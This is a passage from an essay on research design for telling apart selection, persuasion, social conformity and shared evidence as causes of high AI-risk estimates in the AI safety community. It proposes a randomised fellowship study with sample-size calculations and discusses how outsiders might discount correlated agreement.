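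Outside shocks can also help separate influence from selection if they change the people around someone without affecting her directly. Suppose an unusually pessimistic mentor has to leave a programme early because of a family illness. If that mentor's fellows end the programme less worried than fellows whose mentors stayed, the mentor's presence probably mattered. News about AI isn't this kind of shock, since everybody hears it. Aral and colleagues caution that truly external shocks are rare, because friends tend to have things in common that expose them to the same events.

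The remaining option is to measure the trait before people join. The Facebook results suggest that age, education and nationality would be poor substitutes for it. Researchers should ask applicants for their p(doom) and how they reacted to other unusual arguments, such as the case for worrying about insect suffering. They should ask before applicants have read much about AI safety, or the answers will already reflect the community's influence.

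If it is too late to ask people about a hidden trait, researchers may be able to infer it from who knows whom, because people with the same trait tend to cluster. Shalizi and McFowland (2016) prove in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* that this can work in large networks, assuming that the clusters capture everything that affects both whom people know and how they behave. A map of the AI safety community's own ties wouldn't reveal a trait that draws people to AI safety in general rather than to a particular cluster within it.

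Randomly assigning fellows to discussion groups has a similar limitation. It can show how the influence of one group differs from that of another, but all the fellows read the same forums and know the same famous estimates. If those raise everyone's p(doom) by 15 points, comparing the groups won't reveal the increase. Detecting it requires a comparison with people who were randomly kept out of the community.

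## Observable patterns that would tell the explanations apart

Selection, persuasive arguments, social comparison and shared evidence can all produce a community that worries about AI. They make different predictions about who becomes more worried, when, and in whose company. This is what we should expect to see if each were the only cause:

| Pattern | Selection | Persuasive arguments | Social comparison | Shared evidence |
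|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates by years of membership | High on arrival, then flat | Rise early, then level off | Move early to the local norm | Change when new evidence appears |
| Spread within discussion groups | Shrinks only if people leave | Shrinks as arguments spread | Shrinks once positions are known | Shrinks as evidence spreads |
| Newcomers in like-minded or mixed groups | No difference | Like-minded groups go further | Like-minded groups go further | Difference fades once all have seen the evidence |
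| Seeing only others' numbers | No change | Little change | Clear change | Change that depends on the others' expertise |
| Anonymous and public estimates | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Members in hubs and isolated members | Same, if equally worried on arrival | Differ if they hear different arguments | Hub members closer to the norm | Same, if they see the same evidence |
| Members and informed outsiders after the same news | No special pattern | Members move more if discussion adds arguments | Members move together | Equal change in odds |
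| Estimates after people leave | Stay the same | Fall slowly as arguments fade | Drift towards new colleagues | Stay the same until new evidence |
| Forecasts that have resolved | No advantage for members | Errors in the direction the forums lean | Errors cluster around the norm | Members more accurate |

### Membership, location and leaving

If a reading group's members agree more in June than in January, this is evidence only against pure selection, and even selection could produce the pattern if the dissenters quit. Comparing separate groups is more useful. Suppose three groups start with average risk estimates of 20%, 22% and 24%. If they end at 15%, 22% and 35%, members probably influenced one another within each group, because the groups diverged. If they end at 28%, 29% and 30%, shared evidence is more likely. No one seems to have published repeated estimates from separate AI safety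 groups.

A difference in p(doom) between members in hubs and isolated members could come from selection or shared evidence rather than social comparison, for the same reasons that make moves to the Bay Area hard to interpret. There don't seem to be any published figures comparing the two groups.

Comparing newcomers with veterans takes only one survey. The closest data come from *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, in which Pedersen and Moss asked effective altruists how they would divide the movement's resources. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% to longtermist causes, a category that includes preventing global catastrophes, while the others would give 29.7%. The year someone got involved made no substantial difference. So time in the movement doesn't seem to change people's priorities much by itself, though close involvement might. Selection could also explain the gap between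 highly engaged respondents and the others, because people who already care about these causes have more reason to get closely involved.

People who leave the community could help tell the explanations apart. Someone who had merely adopted her colleagues' risk estimates should drift towards those of her new colleagues, while someone who arrived worried, or who saw good evidence, should stay worried. But some people leave because they have become less worried, so low estimates among former members could be due to selection. Researchers would need an estimate from each person's last week and another from a year later, ideally from people who left for reasons unrelated to their views on AI. For example, some people in the field lost their funding, regardless of their views, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of their risk estimates.

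### Numbers, audiences and company

Showing people their colleagues' estimates without any reasons helps to separate social comparison from persuasive arguments. A shift towards those estimates could still come from shared evidence rather than social comparison, because an informed person's estimate is itself evidence. An experimenter could test this by also showing estimates from equally expert strangers. If a newcomer moves as far towards the strangers' estimates as towards her colleagues', she is probably treating the estimates as information. If she moves only towards her colleagues' estimates, social comparison is more likely.

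Relevant data may already exist in Delphi surveys, in which experts answer several times and get anonymous feedback from the group between rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 such studies on the future of AI. The 272 experts who rated AI risks in late 2025 also took part in a Delphi survey, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their answers in each round could show how much the group's numbers influenced them. However, Delphi organisers often pass on comments along with the numbers, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Without a comparison group that answers twice and gets no feedback, changes the experts would have made anyway would also look like influence.

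A gap between signed and anonymous estimates would point to social pressure, but that pressure may not come from other members. After two conversations with people who might be put off by high probabilities of transformative AI, one commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results* noticed having given uncharacteristically low numbers. Such pressure from outsiders makes the community look less worried than it is. Researchers would therefore need three versions of the question: anonymous, signed for colleagues, and signed for the public. The existing anonymous polls and public statements mostly can't be matched to the same people.

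Randomly assigning newcomers to like-minded or mixed groups would rule out selection, but it wouldn't tell the two theories of group polarization apart, because both predict that like-minded groups will become more extreme. Telling them apart would require evenly split groups like the ones in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*.

Random assignment rules out selection but not the effects of shared surroundings, as *An Assessment of Health Behavior Peer Effects in Peking University Dormitories* describes. Randomly assigned roommates might have similar habits because they all live near a gym, for example. In AI safety, a mentor might show one group an alarming experiment, and its members would all become more worried without having influenced one another. No one seems to have run a random-assignment experiment on beliefs about AI risk.

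### News and resolved forecasts

If members of the AI safety community and informed outsiders respond to the same evidence in the same way, news such as the AI break-ins of 2026 should multiply both groups' estimated odds of catastrophe by about the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has comparable data on AI's expected impact, rated on a ten-point scale. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 points because the superforecasters raised their ratings more, which fits the shared-evidence explanation.

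Over the same period, the gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 points. This doesn't clearly contradict the explanation, because the public had probably seen less of the evidence, but it does mean that the outsiders in such a comparison have to be well informed. Another round of the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AI causing mass deaths could extend the comparison to risk, if researchers also identified which panelists belong to the AI safety community.

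Selection could produce the same pattern as influence in this row. People who join because they take strange arguments seriously may also take alarming news more seriously, so members might respond more strongly to such news than outsiders even if they never spoke to one another.

Better evidence should make members better forecasters of AI progress. The experts in the 2022 tournament came closer than the superforecasters on three AI tests, though they still underestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from within the community, overestimated the pace of progress, which has been about 70–90% as fast as it predicted, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Errors in both directions are slight evidence against a shared bias towards overestimating AI.

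Near-term forecasts can distinguish people who disagree about when very capable AI will arrive, though they can't settle whether AI will cause extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than those who expected it later. If members of the AI safety community forecast more accurately than others, selection could also explain this, because the field may attract good forecasters.

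### Questions nobody joined for

Members' p(doom) is hard to interpret because it may be the reason they joined. Researchers could instead ask about something that played no part in anyone's decision to join, such as whether copies of one AI model are better or worse at monitoring each other than different models would be, or whether evaluators should publish a company's redacted evidence after a year. A good question is one that members haven't discussed yet but soon will, and whose answer doesn't follow from being worried about AI.

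Selection on general worry can still create some agreement on such a question if worried people tend to answer it in a particular way. Suppose members are 1.5 standard deviations more worried than outsiders, and the correlation between worry and the answer is 0.3 among outsiders. If the relationship is linear, members' average answer would differ from outsiders' by 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits outsiders evenly, about 67% of members would say yes.

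If 90% of members said yes, selection on worry would be a poor explanation, because the correlation between worry and answers would have to be about 0.85. With a correlation of 0.3, selection on worry would also barely make members' answers more alike, since the standard deviation of their answers would fall by only 5% even if every member were equally worried.

Members might share some other trait, such as training in philosophy, that both drew them to the community and affects their answers. Researchers should therefore ask the question before any discussion and again a few months later. A shared trait can explain why members agree at the start, but it is a worse explanation for agreement that grows most among those who discuss the question most.

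The effect of traits can still look like influence if people answer almost at random at first and settle on their real view after some thought. The study therefore needs a comparison group of members who think about the question alone. If they come to agree with each other as much as the members who talk, discussion isn't the cause.

Shared evidence also predicts growing agreement, so the test needs several groups that don't talk to each other. These groups should arrive at the same answer if their members respond to the same evidence, but may settle on opposite answers if members mostly follow one another.

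In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment of this kind on American politics. They chose 20 issues on which Democrats and Republicans had little existing opinion, such as whether robots should work as lawyers. They randomly divided 2,271 people into ten "worlds". In eight of the worlds, but not the other two, participants could see which party had agreed more with each statement so far.

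Seeing the parties' positions more than doubled the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the direction of the gap was largely due to chance. For 13 of the statements, Democrats were the more supportive party in some worlds and Republicans in others. The answers of the first ten people in a world predicted its later party gap fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), while the gap in the worlds without influence predicted it poorly (0.18).

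If AI safety groups behaved this way on new questions, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. But they may well behave differently, because participants in the experiment clicked through unfamiliar statements without seeing any arguments, and the survey reminded them of their party each time. Safety researchers would spend longer on a technical question, and some would look for evidence.

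The February 2026 poll of community leaders was close to a new-question test. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, a concern that probably brought few of them into the field. A critic and an organiser disagreed about how much the summit's memos had influenced the answers. If the poll had recorded which memos each respondent had read, comparing early and late answers could have helped settle the dispute.

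### A feasible fellowship study

Fellowships are a practical place to test several of these predictions, because newcomers arrive together and the organisers already decide who gets in and who talks to whom. The important thing is to reach people early. Santoro, in *Do Political Beliefs Drive Environment Selection?*, first contacted students before they had settled into university life, then followed their friendships, groups and attitudes for a year and a half. An AI safety version could work like this:

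1. All applicants give a private p(doom) and answer several new questions. The selection committee never sees the answers, or applicants would write whatever they thought would get them in.
2. The committee shortlists 150 qualified people and draws 24 places by lot.
3. The organisers randomly form like-minded or mixed groups of eight. They also randomly give each group one of two reading lists, either the field's usual texts or a list that gives half its space to sceptics.
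4. They pay half of the people who lost the lottery to read one of the lists alone.
5. After six months, everyone who received a list gets the other one.
6. Everyone answers again at the end of the programme, at six months and after a year, including people who now work elsewhere.

If winners and losers of the fellowship lottery were equally worried about AI risk when they applied and remain equally worried a year later, selection is the best explanation for any gap between them and other AI researchers. If the winners become much more worried than the losers, something about the fellowship changed their minds.

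If the two reading lists led to different estimates and the difference disappeared once everyone had read both, that would favour persuasive arguments, because people's estimates had depended on which arguments they had read. If fellows and solitary readers ended up near the same estimate, whatever group the fellows were in, shared evidence would be the better explanation. A lasting difference between groups that had read the same material would favour social comparison, especially if it were larger in signed estimates than in anonymous ones.

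Organisers should also ask fellows who their friends are and, separately, whom they talk to about AI. In *Picking People or Pushing Politics*, Lazer, Rubineau and Neblo (2009) similarly distinguished students' friends from the people they talked to about politics. They surveyed students in a residential fellowship at 14 American universities at the start of the 2008 academic year and again just after the presidential election. New students' left–right positions moved towards those of their close friends, while the people they talked politics with had little detectable effect. There was also little sign that students had picked friends for their politics.

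If the same is true in AI safety, liking one's colleagues may matter more than hearing their arguments. But the students named their friends only in the second survey, so some may have changed their views first and then befriended people who shared their new views. Fellowship organisers should therefore ask about friendships early on as well as later.

If the organisers reject a lottery, they can compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed out. *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education* (Conn, Lovison and Mo, 2020) did this for Teach for America, which places graduates as teachers in poor American schools. Taking part lowered support for charter schools by 12 points on a 100-point scale, but didn't change views on teachers' unions. The programme evidently changed some members' beliefs, but the comparison can't show whether they were responding to their classrooms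 or to one another. Only 21% of the applicants contacted completed the survey, so an AI safety study should pay rejected applicants to answer.

### Would one cohort be enough?

The number of fellows needed depends mostly on how large an effect we want to detect. If estimates have a standard deviation of 24 points, as in the leaders' poll, and a person's estimates at application and a year later correlate at 0.7, the standard deviation remaining after adjusting for the first estimate is 24 × √(1 − 0.7²), or about 17 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, each half of an experiment then needs about 15.7 × (17/d)² people, where d is the difference to detect, in points.

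People in the same group also affect each other, so eight of them provide less information than eight strangers. If estimates within a group correlate at 0.1, the study needs 1.7 times as many people. If a fifth drop out, the total goes up by another quarter. These are the results for comparing two reading lists or two kinds of group:

| Difference to detect | Fellows needed if all were independent | Fellows needed in practice |
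|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 64 | About 140 |
| 6 points | 256 | About 540 |
| 3 points | 1,025 | About 2,200 |

For comparison, the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* raised its estimates by 6 points on average. The difference between two kinds of discussion group could easily be smaller than this before-to-after change, and in the Finnish experiments it was only a few percent of the scale.

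One cohort of 24 fellows would therefore be far too small to show why people's estimates change. It could reliably detect only differences of about 29 points or more between two kinds of group, and its three groups couldn't cover the four combinations of group type and reading list. If 14 fellowships of this size ran the same study, their 336 fellows would be enough to detect differences of about 8 points or more.

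A single cohort could do much better at showing whether the fellowship changes people at all, because the applicants who lost the lottery add a large comparison group. With 24 fellows and 126 of these applicants, and the same assumptions about drop-out and groups, the study could detect a difference of about 15 points, which is less than the 20-point gap between the median AI author and the median community leader. So one cohort could probably show whether a fellowship has an effect large enough to explain that gap, unless many of the rejected applicants joined similar programmes elsewhere. Detecting a smaller effect that builds up over years in the field would require a longer and larger study.

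### From the cause of a belief to its credibility

Suppose studies like these showed that social comparison explains most of the similarity. An outsider who had raised her p(doom) from 5% to 15% only because so many safety researchers agree should then reverse most of that increase. She would have no reason to go below 5%, because learning that people copied one another isn't evidence that they are wrong. If part of the increase came from an argument she had read, she should keep that part, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on how it became popular.

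The size of the discount depends on how strongly people's errors are correlated. If the errors in n people's estimates have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.3, fifty people are equivalent to about three independent people, and adding more people can't raise that number above about 3.3. The outsider should still give some weight to the equivalent of three independent people who have thought about the question for years.

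Other causes call for different corrections. If selection explains the agreement, she should ask how many people considered the case and turned away. It is impressive if the case convinced 33 of the 40 people who examined it, and much less so if it convinced 33 of 1,000. If the argument pool is skewed, she should look for the missing arguments. If members agree because of shared evidence, their agreement is a good sign that the evidence persuades people who know it well. But she should count that evidence only once, and it could still be misleading.

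Someone who discounts agreement within the safety community should apply the same corrections to agreement among sceptics, who also chose their field and the people around them. Discounting only the safety community's agreement will make the estimate of AI risk too low for reasons unrelated to AI.

Such results would require members to reconsider their own estimates. Suppose fellows in like-minded groups ended the year with an average estimate of 30% and those in mixed groups with 20%. Random assignment caused the difference and carries no information about AI, so at least one of these averages must be off. A fellow at 30% would have good reason to find out what the mixed groups had discussed, but she shouldn't simply switch to 20%, because the mixed groups might be wrong.
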